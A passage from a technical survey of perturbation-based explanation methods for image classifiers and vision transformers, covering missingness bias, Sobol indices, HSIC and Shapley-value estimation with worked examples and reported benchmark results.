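*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* still uses the argument of Jain and colleagues, discarding tokens on the grounds that this causes no missingness bias at all. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, given the drift without fine-tuning. Concern about missingness bias also extends to tests of explanations, where *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) criticises metrics that count any change of class.

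Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the bias in a transformer trained on brain scans. In their example, blacking out irrelevant patches of a scan while leaving its tumour visible changed the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy". They measure the bias across a dataset as the KL divergence between the class frequencies predicted for masked images and those predicted for intact ones.

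Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, adjusts the classifier's output without changing the classifier itself. If $z$ is the list of raw class scores for a masked image, MCal replaces it with $Wz + b$. They train the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ on pairs of masked and intact images, using the classifier's prediction for the intact image as the target. The training problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and the runs they timed took at most five seconds. They fit a separate correction for each fraction of hidden patches because the bias grows with that fraction.

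On one of their three medical image collections, the bias was 0.170 for the unmodified transformer, 0.150 with attention masks and 0.0088 with MCal. Attention masking helped less than the ImageNet results would suggest. LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, also improved for the brain scans, where the patches they ranked highest preserved more of the original confidence when shown alone.

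However, the measure can miss changes in predictions that cancel out. If half the scans show tumours and a mask reverses every prediction, the class frequencies don't change and the measured bias is zero. The training target is also debatable, since MCal learns to recover the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour itself. The correction has $m^2 + m$ parameters for $m$ classes, about a million for ImageNet, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes. A single correction for all fractions usually did worse than retraining.

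Classifiers always need some image, so they have no image-free output to compare removal methods against. Models that answer questions about images can also run on the question alone. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, used that text-only output as a baseline to test six removal methods on Qwen3-VL-4B, with 100 questions about whether an object appears in a picture. They hid the whole image with each method and used KL divergence to measure how far the answer probabilities differed from the text-only ones. Attention masking came closest, at 0.37. Replacing the image tokens with an average gave 1.38, and replacing them with a padding token gave 1.45. Black patches gave 2.72, blur 3.14 and grey patches 3.27.

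The choice mattered less for comparisons between examples. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues scored each question by how strongly its wording, rather than the image, drove the answer. All the other methods ranked the 100 questions much as attention masking did, with rank correlations of at least 0.947, although the average score shifted from −0.33 to as low as −0.61. These rankings compare whole questions, not patches within an image, so they don't show that attribution maps would be equally stable.

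## Measuring dependence with Sobol indices and HSIC

Dependence methods score many random masks, as LIME and RISE do, but treat the scores as a statistical sample. Let $M_i$ be 1 if a random mask $M$ leaves patch $i$ visible and 0 if it hides the patch, and let $Y = f(M)$ be the class score. The classifier is deterministic, so $Y$ varies only because the mask is random. If patch $i$ has no influence, knowing $M_i$ doesn't help predict $Y$. Dependence methods therefore measure a patch's importance by how strongly $Y$ depends on $M_i$.

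This approach comes from sensitivity analysis, which engineers use to find the inputs that cause most of the variation in a simulation's output. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) applied the field's standard measure, the Sobol index, to image classifiers. The index divides the variance of the class score among patches and groups of patches. Novello and colleagues later used the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which compares whole distributions of scores and needs fewer runs of the classifier.

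### Splitting the variance

Suppose an experimenter tosses a separate fair coin for each patch to decide whether to show it. The class score is then a sum of terms for single patches, pairs and larger groups:

$$f(M) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(M_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(M_i, M_j) + \dots$$

The constant $f_\emptyset$ is the mean score over all masks. The term for one patch is the amount by which its visibility shifts that mean, $f_i(M_i) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid M_i] - f_\emptyset$. The term for a pair is the part of the joint shift that the separate terms leave over:

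$$f_{ij}(M_i, M_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid M_i, M_j] - f_i(M_i) - f_j(M_j) - f_\emptyset.$$

The three-patch classifier gives 0.9 if A or B is visible and 0.1 otherwise, and its mean score is 0.7. The mean is 0.9 when A is visible and 0.5 when A is hidden, so $f_A$ is $+0.2$ in the first case and $-0.2$ in the second. The same holds for B, and every term that involves C is zero.

| Visible | $f_\emptyset$ | $f_A$ | $f_B$ | $f_{AB}$ | Class score |
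|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Only A | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.9 |
| Only B | 0.7 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Every term except the constant averages to zero, and no two terms correlate. The product $f_A f_B$ averages to zero because the two coins are independent. The product $f_A f_{AB}$ does too, because for either value of $M_A$ the term $f_{AB}$ averages to zero over $M_B$. The variance of the sum is therefore the sum of the variances:

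$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(f_i) + \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Var}(f_{ij}) + \dots$$

A term's Sobol index is its variance divided by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. In the example, the total variance is 0.12, and $f_A$, $f_B$ and $f_{AB}$ each contribute 0.04. A, B and their interaction therefore each account for a third of the variance, and C's index is 0.

A map needs one number per patch, and there are two natural choices. The first-order index counts only the patch's separate effect, while the total index adds every interaction in which the patch takes part:

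$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid M_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

Here $M_{\sim i}$ is the visibility of all the other patches, so the total index measures how much the score still varies, on average, when every patch except $i$ is fixed. A has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. The total indices of A and B add up to 4/3 because both include the interaction, whereas Shapley values would divide the interaction between A and B.

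Fel and colleagues describe the first-order index as an approximation to occlusion, since both consider one region at a time. In the example, however, occlusion gives A and B scores of zero, while the first-order index gives them positive scores because it averages over all the other patches' states, including those in which the substitute is missing.

The variance can be split even though neighbouring patches of a photograph usually have related content, because only the masks need to be independent, and the experimenter controls those. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) show that when the inputs are dependent, the total variance includes covariances between the terms as well as the variance of each term. A procedure that tends to hide neighbouring patches together would cause this problem.

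### Estimating Sobol indices from masks

Listing every mask is possible with three patches but not with 49 or 196, so Fel and colleagues estimate the indices from samples. They draw two independent lists of $N$ masks, $P$ and $Q$. For each region $i$ they make a third list, $P^{(i)}$, by copying $P$ and replacing only region $i$'s values with those from $Q$. Masks $P_j$ and $P_j^{(i)}$ then differ in a single region, and any difference between their scores must come from it:

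$$\hat S_{T_i} = \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(P_j) - f(P_j^{(i)})\big)^2.$$

$\hat V$ is the variance of the scores in list $P$. The factor of one half is there because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice their variance. Masks $Q_j$ and $P_j^{(i)}$, by contrast, have only region $i$ in common, so comparing their scores gives the first-order index:

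$$\hat S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(Q_j) - f(P_j^{(i)})\big)^2.$$

With $d$ regions there are $d+2$ lists, so the method takes $N(d+2)$ forward passes, or runs of the classifier. Fel and colleagues use an 11 by 11 grid and $N = 32$, so they need $32 \times 123 = 3{,}936$ passes per image. They choose the masks from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the possible masks more evenly than independent random draws.

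Their masks also differ from coin tosses because they can take any value between 0 and 1. With a black baseline, a value of 0.3 dims a region to 30% of its brightness instead of hiding it. Intermediate values also allow stronger or weaker blur, but they don't fit token dropping, where a patch is either present or absent.

On 2,000 ImageNet images, the total index gave a deletion score of 0.121 for ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, compared with 0.127 for RISE and 0.235 for removing pixels at random. Halving the number of passes to 1,968 barely changed the score (0.123), but cutting it to 492 raised the score to 0.151. The first-order index scored worse, at 0.170, even with the full number of passes. Fel and colleagues take this gap between the two indices as evidence that interactions matter.

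Part of the gap may be sampling error. The total index compares masks that differ in one region, so the effects of the other 120 regions largely cancel out. The first-order index compares masks that have only one region in common, and 32 pairs are few for separating that region's effect from the effects of the others.

### Comparing distributions with HSIC

A first-order Sobol index detects only changes in the mean score. HSIC can detect any change in the score's distribution, including a change in its spread. It does this by replacing each value with a list of features and measuring covariance between the features.

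A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two values and equals an inner product of their features, $l(y, y') = \langle \psi(y), \psi(y')\rangle$. Novello and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel for the class scores,

$$l(y, y') = \exp\!\big(-(y-y')^2/2\sigma^2\big),$$

which is 1 for equal scores and approaches 0 as they move apart. They set the width $\sigma$ to the median of the recorded scores. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, but the calculation never needs to list them, only to evaluate $l$. A second kernel, $k$, with features $\varphi$, compares two states of a patch's visibility.

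The cross-covariance operator contains the covariance of every visibility feature with every score feature:

$$C_i = \mathbb{E}\big[(\varphi(M_i) - \mu_M)\otimes(\psi(Y) - \mu_Y)\big],$$

where $\mu_M$ and $\mu_Y$ are the average features. HSIC is the sum of the squares of its entries, $\|C_i\|^2_{HS}$. For sufficiently rich kernels, including the Gaussian, it is zero only if the patch's visibility and the class score are independent. Multiplying out the square leaves an expression in the kernels alone, with $M_i'$ and $Y'$ from a second, independent mask:

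$$\mathrm{HSIC}_i = \mathbb{E}[k(M_i,M_i')\,l(Y,Y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(M_i,M_i')]\,\mathbb{E}[l(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}'[k(M_i,M_i')]\;\mathbb{E}'[l(Y,Y')]\big].$$

In the last term, $\mathbb{E}'$ averages over the second mask while the first stays fixed. If pairs of masks that agree on patch $i$ tend to have similar scores, the first term is large and HSIC is positive.

To estimate it from $p$ masks, let $K$ be the $p \times p$ table of similarities between the patch's states and $L$ the table of similarities between the scores. With $H = I - \tfrac{1}{p}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which subtracts row and column averages, the estimate is

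$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_i = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(p-1)^2}.$$

The complete method has five steps.

1. Divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid and draw $p$ masks that show each of the 49 cells with probability one half. Novello and colleagues use Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the masks evenly over the possibilities.
2. Black out the hidden cells and run the classifier on each of the $p$ images.
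3. Compute the table $L$ from the scores, once for the whole image.
4. For each cell, compute $K$ from its column of zeros and ones, then the HSIC estimate.
5. Enlarge the 49 values smoothly to the size of the image.

The estimates for all cells use the same $p$ passes through the network. The tables have $p^2$ entries, but processing them takes negligible time compared with running the network.

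### What HSIC measures with fair-coin masks

Visibility has only two states, so the formula simplifies. Let $k$ be 1 if two states are equal and 0 if they differ. For a fair coin, subtracting the average leaves $+\tfrac12$ for equal states and $-\tfrac12$ for different ones. If $s_i$ is $+1$ for a visible patch and $-1$ for a hidden one, this centred kernel is simply $\tfrac12 s_i s_i'$. Its average is zero, so only the first of the three terms in HSIC survives:

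$$\mathrm{HSIC}_i = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[s_i s_i'\, l(Y,Y')] = \tfrac12\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[s_i\,\psi(Y)]\big\|^2.$$

Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average score features with the patch shown and hidden. Each state occurs half the time, so $\mathbb{E}[s_i\,\psi(Y)] = \tfrac12(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$ and

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_i = \tfrac18\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_0\|^2.$$

HSIC is therefore one eighth of the squared kernel distance between the outputs with the patch shown and the outputs with it hidden.

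The linear kernel $l(y,y') = yy'$ has the score itself as its only feature, so the distance is the difference between two mean scores. In the three-patch classifier, A and B each get $(0.9 - 0.5)^2/8 = 0.02$. C gets 0 because the mean is 0.7 whether C is kept or masked. The estimator gives A about 0.026 when applied to the eight possible masks, because it divides by $7^2$ rather than $8^2$. This difference is negligible with hundreds of masks.

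In this special case, linear HSIC is half the variance of the first-order term $f_i$, so it ranks patches exactly as the first-order Sobol index does. It is also half the square of RISE's score after subtracting the average, or $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$ for A. With unlimited masks of the same kind, RISE and linear HSIC would rank the patches that raise the score in the same order.

HSIC has an advantage when the number of masks is limited, because $H$ removes the averages. RISE's estimate for C rose to 0.77 when C was visible in 55 of 100 masks, but linear HSIC stays at 0 if the mean score is 0.7 both in those 55 masks and in the other 45.

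A Gaussian kernel on the scores makes HSIC sensitive to changes other than the mean. Suppose a classifier's input has two patches, D and E. If D is visible, the score is always 0.5. If D is hidden, the score is 0.9 with E visible and 0.1 with E hidden. The mean is 0.5 whether or not D is visible, so D's first-order Sobol index and linear HSIC are both zero. Gaussian HSIC with $\sigma = 0.5$ is about 0.023 for D, because hiding D spreads the scores out, and about 0.045 for E. The total Sobol index also detects D, with a value of 1/2, but estimating it requires paired masks.

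### Separating an interaction from its parts

The dependence of the score on a pair of patches includes their separate effects as well as their interaction. Novello and colleagues want to subtract the separate effects:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_{i \times j} = \mathrm{HSIC}_{(i,j)} - \mathrm{HSIC}_i - \mathrm{HSIC}_j.$$

This works only with a suitable kernel for the pair. The obvious kernel, which is 1 if each patch has the same state in both masks and 0 otherwise, is unsuitable. In the three-patch classifier with a linear output kernel, it gives 0.03 for A and B together. Subtracting the individual scores of 0.02 each leaves $-0.01$, but a squared distance can't be negative. The result is also $-0.01$ for A and C, which don't interact.

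The remedy is to build the pair's kernel from the centred kernel $k_0 = \tfrac12 s_i s_i'$:

$$k_{ij} = \big(1 + k_0(M_i, M_i')\big)\big(1 + k_0(M_j, M_j')\big) = 1 + k_0^{(i)} + k_0^{(j)} + k_0^{(i)}k_0^{(j)}.$$

The constant contributes nothing to HSIC, the two middle terms give exactly the separate effects, and the product gives the interaction. A and B together now have an HSIC of 0.05, which leaves 0.01 for their interaction. A and C together have 0.02, which leaves 0 for theirs. For other mask distributions, the centred kernel involves integrals that can be hard to compute. Novello and colleagues prove that these integrals reduce to the constant $\tfrac12$ when the mask values are fair coin flips.

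They also tested the method on a function of three inputs in which only the second and third interact as a pair. With an ordinary Gaussian kernel for the inputs and 10,000 samples, the subtraction gave about $-0.0043$ for each of the other pairs and 0.0029 for the interacting pair. A kernel that meets the condition gave less than 0.00001 for the other pairs and about 0.0008 for the interacting pair.

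For a photograph of a puma, the cell with the highest individual HSIC, 8.2, covered an eye and the forehead, but the interaction between the left and right whiskers was higher, at 9.2. This prediction may therefore depend most on a relation between two regions, which an ordinary heat map cannot show. In the paper's three other images, the strongest interaction was weaker than the strongest cell: 19.6 against 40.6 for a snake, 6.6 against 11.4 for skiers on a mountain and 6.3 against 18.8 for a roof.

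The comparison of 9.2 with 8.2 needs some care. The kernel multiplies a separate effect by $\tfrac12$ but a pairwise interaction by $\tfrac14$, which is why the interaction in the three-patch classifier gets 0.01 and each patch 0.02, although all three contribute equally to the variance. By this reasoning, the whiskers matter even more than the figures suggest. But the estimates are noisy, and a 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs and only 49 cells, so the largest pair estimate is more likely than the largest cell estimate to be large by chance. Novello and colleagues also chose the four images for illustration, since many images show no significant interaction.

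### Speed and faithfulness on ImageNet

Novello and colleagues tested HSIC on 1,000 ImageNet images and four convolutional networks. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with the time per explanation on one graphics processor.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 764 passes | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.96 |
| HSIC, 1,536 passes | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.67 |
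| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.43 |
| Sobol, total index | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.25 |
| LIME | 0.186 | 0.472 | 6.48 |

HSIC had the best deletion score of these methods on all four networks, and RISE had the best insertion score on all four. HSIC's lead over RISE in deletion on ResNet-50 is small relative to the reported errors of 0.003 for HSIC and 0.004 for RISE. The lead is clearer on MobileNetV2, where HSIC scored 0.094 and RISE scored 0.115. Faithfulness correlation did not distinguish the methods. On ResNet-50 it was 0.202 for HSIC, 0.182 for RISE and 0.230 for Sobol, each with an error of about 0.034.

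The Sobol scores that Novello and colleagues report match those of Fel and colleagues to three decimals on all four networks, for both deletion and insertion, although Fel and colleagues used 2,000 images. Novello and colleagues probably reused the earlier scores. If so, the Sobol and HSIC scores they compare come from different sets of images.

HSIC is about eight times faster than RISE because it makes fewer forward passes. In theory, HSIC needs $p$ passes for an error of order $1/\sqrt{p}$, while the Sobol estimator needs $p(d+2)$, or 51 times as many for $d = 49$ cells. The Sobol estimator needs more passes because it estimates total indices, which require pairs of masks that differ in one cell. HSIC needs fewer because it doesn't estimate total indices, not because it uses a kernel. With fair-coin masks, the same $p$ passes would also be enough to estimate every first-order Sobol index,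 which requires only the mean score with each cell shown and hidden.

The results also weaken Fel and colleagues' case for interactions. HSIC scores each cell by itself, much like a first-order index, yet it gets a better deletion score than the total index. The first-order index probably did poorly at least partly because of how they estimated it.

Using fewer passes helps only if the map has already stabilized. Novello and colleagues computed reference maps for 100 images with 13,000 passes each, then measured their rank correlation with maps made with fewer passes. HSIC approached its reference much faster than RISE and Sobol approached theirs. In a similar test with 10,000-pass references, Fel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE after 1,000 passes. Both tests compare each method with its own reference map, so they measure repeatability, not whether the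 map describes the classifier correctly.

### Why sharp maps do better on deletion

Novello and colleagues attribute the split between deletion and insertion to the shape of the maps. HSIC's maps are sharp, with a few high cells, while RISE's spread over a wider area. Deletion starts from the intact image, so removing the decisive cells that a sharp map identifies makes the score fall at once, and the order of the remaining pixels then hardly matters. Insertion starts from a black image, where one small part of an object may not be enough for recognition. A diffuse map also adds the area around that part, and this secondary information raises the score.

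Both tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so a map's contrast cannot affect the results by itself. For example, squaring RISE's centred scores would make its map look sharper without changing the ranking of the patches that raise the score. The results depend on whether the top-ranked pixels cluster in one place or include separate regions. RISE's soft, randomly shifted masks do change the ranking, because they spread a cell's importance over its neighbours.

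Varying the size of HSIC's grid on MobileNetV2 supports the explanation. With a coarse 6 by 6 grid, the average insertion score was 0.402 and the deletion score was 0.097. With a 10 by 10 grid, insertion worsened to 0.340 while deletion improved to 0.090. Part of the difference between two methods can therefore come from a setting of one of them.

Object detection is an exception. Novello and colleagues compared HSIC with D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, in explaining the boxes that the detector YOLOv4 drew on 1,000 photographs. HSIC was worse on deletion (0.088 against 0.074) but better on insertion (0.658 against 0.634). The sharpness of the maps therefore doesn't determine the result in every task.

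Fel et al. and Novello et al. both consider deletion the better test because its images stay closer to the original. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) found support for this with ResNet-50. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the network's normal range, while 80% of the deletion score came from images within it. But the paper also found that the ranking of methods by deletion changes greatly with the baseline value, more than the ranking by insertion does. HSIC's lead on deletion comes from tests that used black pixels as the baseline, as its own masks do, and might not hold with a different baseline value.

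### Effects that the scores leave out

Variances and squared distances are never negative, so neither method shows whether a patch raises or lowers the class score. In a picture of a cat and a dog, hiding the dog may raise the score for "cat". The dog's patches then get high importance for "cat", just as the cat's do.

Fel and colleagues tried to restore the direction of each patch's effect by multiplying its total index by the sign of its occlusion score. On Pascal VOC, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object, this raised VGG16's pointing-game accuracy from 87.7% to 89.8% but lowered ResNet-50's from 89.6% to 86.7%. On ImageNet, where most images have one main object, the signed version had a worse deletion score on ResNet50V2, 0.145 against 0.121. The occlusion sign is unreliable when other patches can substitute for the hidden one, because the occlusion score is then near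 zero. With fair-coin masks, the difference between the mean scores with the patch shown and hidden would provide a sign without further model runs.

Squaring also hides the kind of interaction. If the three-patch classifier instead gave 0.9 only when A and B were both visible, the first-order Sobol indices would still be 1/3, the interaction would still be 1/3, and linear HSIC would still give 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. The numbers are the same whether either patch is enough or both are necessary. So we can't tell from the value of 9.2 for the puma's whiskers whether one whisker region can replace the other or the network needs both.

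A map of per-patch HSIC values can also miss a patch completely. Suppose the class score is 0.9 when exactly one of A and B is visible and 0.1 otherwise (an exclusive or). Whether A is visible or hidden, the score is 0.9 half the time and 0.1 half the time. Because the distribution doesn't change, A's HSIC is zero with any kernel, and so is its first-order Sobol index. RISE also misses A, giving it the same average score of 0.5 that any irrelevant patch would get.

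In this case, the total Sobol index of A is 1 and the linear HSIC of the interaction is 0.04, so these quantities do show that A matters. Novello and colleagues use a similar example to argue for their interaction kernel. They also tried total indices based on HSIC but found no significant improvement in the maps. Exact cancellation is probably rare in photographs, but a patch that acts mostly through interactions can still rank too low, with no sign of the error in the map.

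Like RISE, HSIC also can't rank the four patches in a cell of the 7 by 7 grid separately. A 14 by 14 grid would take no more passes for a given $p$, but each cell would have a smaller effect relative to the same noise. HSIC is also exposed to missingness bias because its masks black out half the image on average. Its binary masks would work with token dropping, unlike the graded masks of Fel and colleagues.

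Better scores on these tests also don't guarantee that a map is useful to people. Fel (2024) reports tests of attribution methods with real users in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, which includes the Sobol method. The maps were enough to identify biases in simple settings but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones. One explanation he considers is that a map shows which parts of an image influence the model but not what the model detects there.

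### Later tests on vision transformers

The main experiments on Sobol indices and HSIC used convolutional networks. Evidence on transformers comes mostly from later work on methods that search directly for influential regions, which compares them with HSIC and RISE. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gave HSIC and RISE 500 passes per image and tested each network on 5,000 ImageNet images that it classified correctly. The networks included two ordinary image classifiers, ViT-L and Swin-L, and three models that classify an image by matching it with text, CLIP, ImageBind and LanguageBind.

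| Transformer | Deletion, HSIC | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, HSIC | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.525 | 0.618 |
| Swin-L | 0.359 | 0.334 | 0.553 | 0.566 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.157 | 0.162 | 0.440 | 0.535 |
| ImageBind | 0.188 | 0.153 | 0.441 | 0.470 |
| LanguageBind | 0.103 | 0.115 | 0.407 | 0.475 |

RISE scores better than HSIC on insertion for all five networks. HSIC scores better on deletion for only three, by at most 0.012, so it lacks the clear lead it has on convolutional networks. HSIC is also no faster when both methods make the same number of passes. On ViT-L, it took 4.4 seconds and RISE took 4.3. HSIC saves computation only if it reaches a given quality with fewer passes, and there is little sign of that in these results at 500 passes.

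*PhaseWin* (2026) reports a better result for HSIC. On 5,000 ImageNet images with CLIP ViT-L/14, HSIC with 1,536 passes beat RISE with 5,000 on both deletion (0.262 against 0.316) and insertion (0.676 against 0.636). The evaluation first divided each image into 50 superpixels and combined the pixel scores within each, so both methods ranked whole regions. This removes much of the difference between sharp and diffuse maps, which may be why RISE lost its usual lead on insertion. HSIC also had three times as many passes as in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

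The type of network doesn't explain the difference in any simple way. In *PhaseWin*'s tests, RISE leads on both scores for a version of CLIP with a convolutional network, while HSIC is slightly ahead on both for an ordinary ResNet-101. On CLIP ViT-L/14, a greedy search that adds one superpixel at a time according to its effect on the output did far better than either method. It reached 0.139 on deletion and 0.824 on insertion with about 1,740 passes, only slightly more than HSIC used.

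Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used HSIC and RISE to explain the activity of internal features, rather than class scores, in six vision transformers. To compare the maps, they took the highest point of each HSIC map and looked up its rank in the RISE map, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is the top. The median rank for each model was between 0.889 and 0.949, so the two methods usually agree on where the most important region lies.

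RISE and HSIC maps agree less about the rest of the image. Colin and colleagues asked people to click where they expected a feature to be active, and scored the clicks against RISE maps. When they scored the same clicks against HSIC maps, the models' median scores fell by 0.061 to 0.136. The two orderings of the six models had a rank correlation of 0.714, which is not statistically significant for so few models.

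## Dividing credit among patches with Shapley values

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide a group's profit among its members. For an image, the members are the patches, and the amount divided is the difference in class score between the full image and an empty one. Unlike Sobol indices and HSIC, Shapley values show whether a patch raises or lowers the class score. They also divide the effect of each interaction among the patches involved.

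### The formula and its axioms

Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ patches, and let $v(S)$ be the class score when only the patches in set $S$ are visible. Imagine starting from an empty image and revealing the patches one at a time in random order. A patch's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it appears:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

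The factor $1/d$ is the probability that exactly $|S|$ patches appear before patch $i$, and the binomial coefficient is the number of sets of that size.

In the three-patch classifier, A raises the score by 0.8 if it appears before B and by 0 if it appears after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so A's Shapley value is 0.4. B also gets 0.4, and C gets 0.

Four axioms single out this rule:

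- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two patches that make the same contribution to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a patch that never changes the score gets zero.
- Linearity: if the class score is a sum of two functions, each patch's value is the sum of its values for the two.

No other rule satisfies all four axioms, as Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) explain in *shapiq*, a paper on software for computing Shapley values. In the example, the values follow from the axioms without the formula. C gets 0 because it is a dummy. A and B get equal shares by symmetry, and their shares must add up to 0.8 by efficiency, so each gets 0.4.

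Shapley values satisfy the axioms but don't fully describe the classifier. If the score were 0.9 only when both A and B were visible, A would raise it only when added after B, and A's Shapley value would again be 0.4. In the exclusive-or example, where the score is high when exactly one of the two is visible, A raises the score by 0.8 if added first and lowers it by 0.8 if added second. Its Shapley value is therefore zero, so Shapley values miss A's effect, just as single-patch HSIC does.

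A related measure, the Banzhaf value, gives up efficiency and weights all sets equally:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The Banzhaf value is the mean score with the patch shown minus the mean score with it hidden, under fair-coin masks. LIME with equal weights therefore estimates it directly, RISE estimates half of it once the average score is subtracted, and linear HSIC is one eighth of its square. A and B also have Banzhaf values of 0.4, but Shapley and Banzhaf values differ when more than two patches can replace each other. If any one of three patches is enough to raise the score by 0.8, each has a Shapley value of 0.27 and a Banzhaf value of 0.2, so the Banzhaf values add up to only 0.6.

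Shapley values also depend on different images than scores from fair-coin masks do. Fair-coin masks over 196 patches almost always leave between 77 and 119 visible. Shapley values give equal weight to every number of visible patches from 0 to 195, so a quarter of the weight falls on images with fewer than 49. The predictions of transformers without fine-tuning change most on such images, which makes Shapley values especially sensitive to how the experimenter removes patches.

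### The cost of estimating Shapley values

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the class score for every set of patches. Muschalik and colleagues treat 16 players (here, patches), or 65,536 sets, as the practical limit, while 196 patches have about $10^{59}$ sets. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) merges a transformer's 144 patches into 9 or 16 blocks and switches each block on or off as a whole, which makes it possible to calculate exact reference values but produces a very coarse map.

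KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, estimates the values from a sample of masks. It relies on the fact that Shapley values are the solution of a weighted least-squares problem:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d} w(|S|)\Big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad w(k) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)},$$

subject to $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. This is a linear fit like LIME's, with different weights, no limit on the number of coefficients and a constraint that enforces efficiency. In the three-patch example, all six sets of one or two patches have the same weight, and the best fit is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.

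For an image with 196 patches, the weights favour masks that show very few patches or nearly all of them. If KernelSHAP draws masks in proportion to these weights, about 17% of the masks show or hide exactly one patch. Drawing a mask that shows exactly one patch is as likely as drawing one that hides exactly one, and each is 49 times as likely as drawing one that shows exactly 98.

The fit has 196 unknowns, and any part of the score that a sum of separate effects can't represent acts as noise. Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needs more than 100,000 runs of a vision transformer to converge. Even with paired sampling, which evaluates each mask together with its complement, it needed 300,000 to 1.2 million runs per image, which took 30 minutes to two hours.

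Many users stop sampling masks far earlier. In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) ran KernelSHAP twice on the same classifiers with 500 masks per image. Each image had only 49 patches, yet the top ten patches from the two runs had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.211. This means the runs shared about three or four of their top ten patches, while two random sets of ten would share about two. With this few masks, the patches a KernelSHAP map highlights depend heavily on which masks were sampled.

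### How ViT Shapley works

Covert and colleagues' ViT Shapley (2022) moves the heavy computation from explanation to training. A second transformer, called the explainer, learns to output Shapley values for any image in one pass. ViT Shapley adapts FastSHAP, an earlier method by Jethani and colleagues, to vision transformers.

1. Define the game. The value $v_{xy}(s)$ is the surrogate's probability for class $y$ when only the patches in mask $s$ of image $x$ are visible. The surrogate is the fine-tuned copy of the classifier, and attention masking removes the hidden patches.
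2. Build the explainer. Covert and colleagues start from the surrogate's weights, remove its classification layer and add one attention block and three fully connected layers. Each patch token then yields one number per class.
3. Draw an image and a set of masks. Each mask has the same probability as in KernelSHAP, and its complement joins it in the sample. The training runs used 64 images at a time with 32 masks each.
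4. Enforce efficiency. The raw outputs rarely have the right sum, so the method divides the shortfall equally among the patches. For example, raw outputs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 exceed a required total of 0.8 by 0.1, so each falls by 0.033.
5. Compare the surrogate's score for each mask with the sum of the visible patches' values, and adjust the explainer to reduce the squared difference.

With $\phi_\theta$ for the explainer, the loss is

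$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\big(v_{xy}(s) - v_{xy}(\mathbf{0}) - s^\top\phi_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big], \qquad \mathbf{1}^\top\phi_\theta(x,y) = v_{xy}(\mathbf{1}) - v_{xy}(\mathbf{0}).$$

Training never uses true Shapley values. They are the outputs that minimise this loss for each image, so an explainer that reached the minimum on every image would produce them exactly.

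The minimum, $\mathcal{L}^*$, is usually above zero. In the three-patch example, the exact Shapley values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 predict a rise of 0.4 when only A is visible, but the true rise is 0.8. The mean squared error across the six masks is 0.107, and no other division of credit can reduce it.

Covert and colleagues prove that the excess over this minimum limits the explainer's error:
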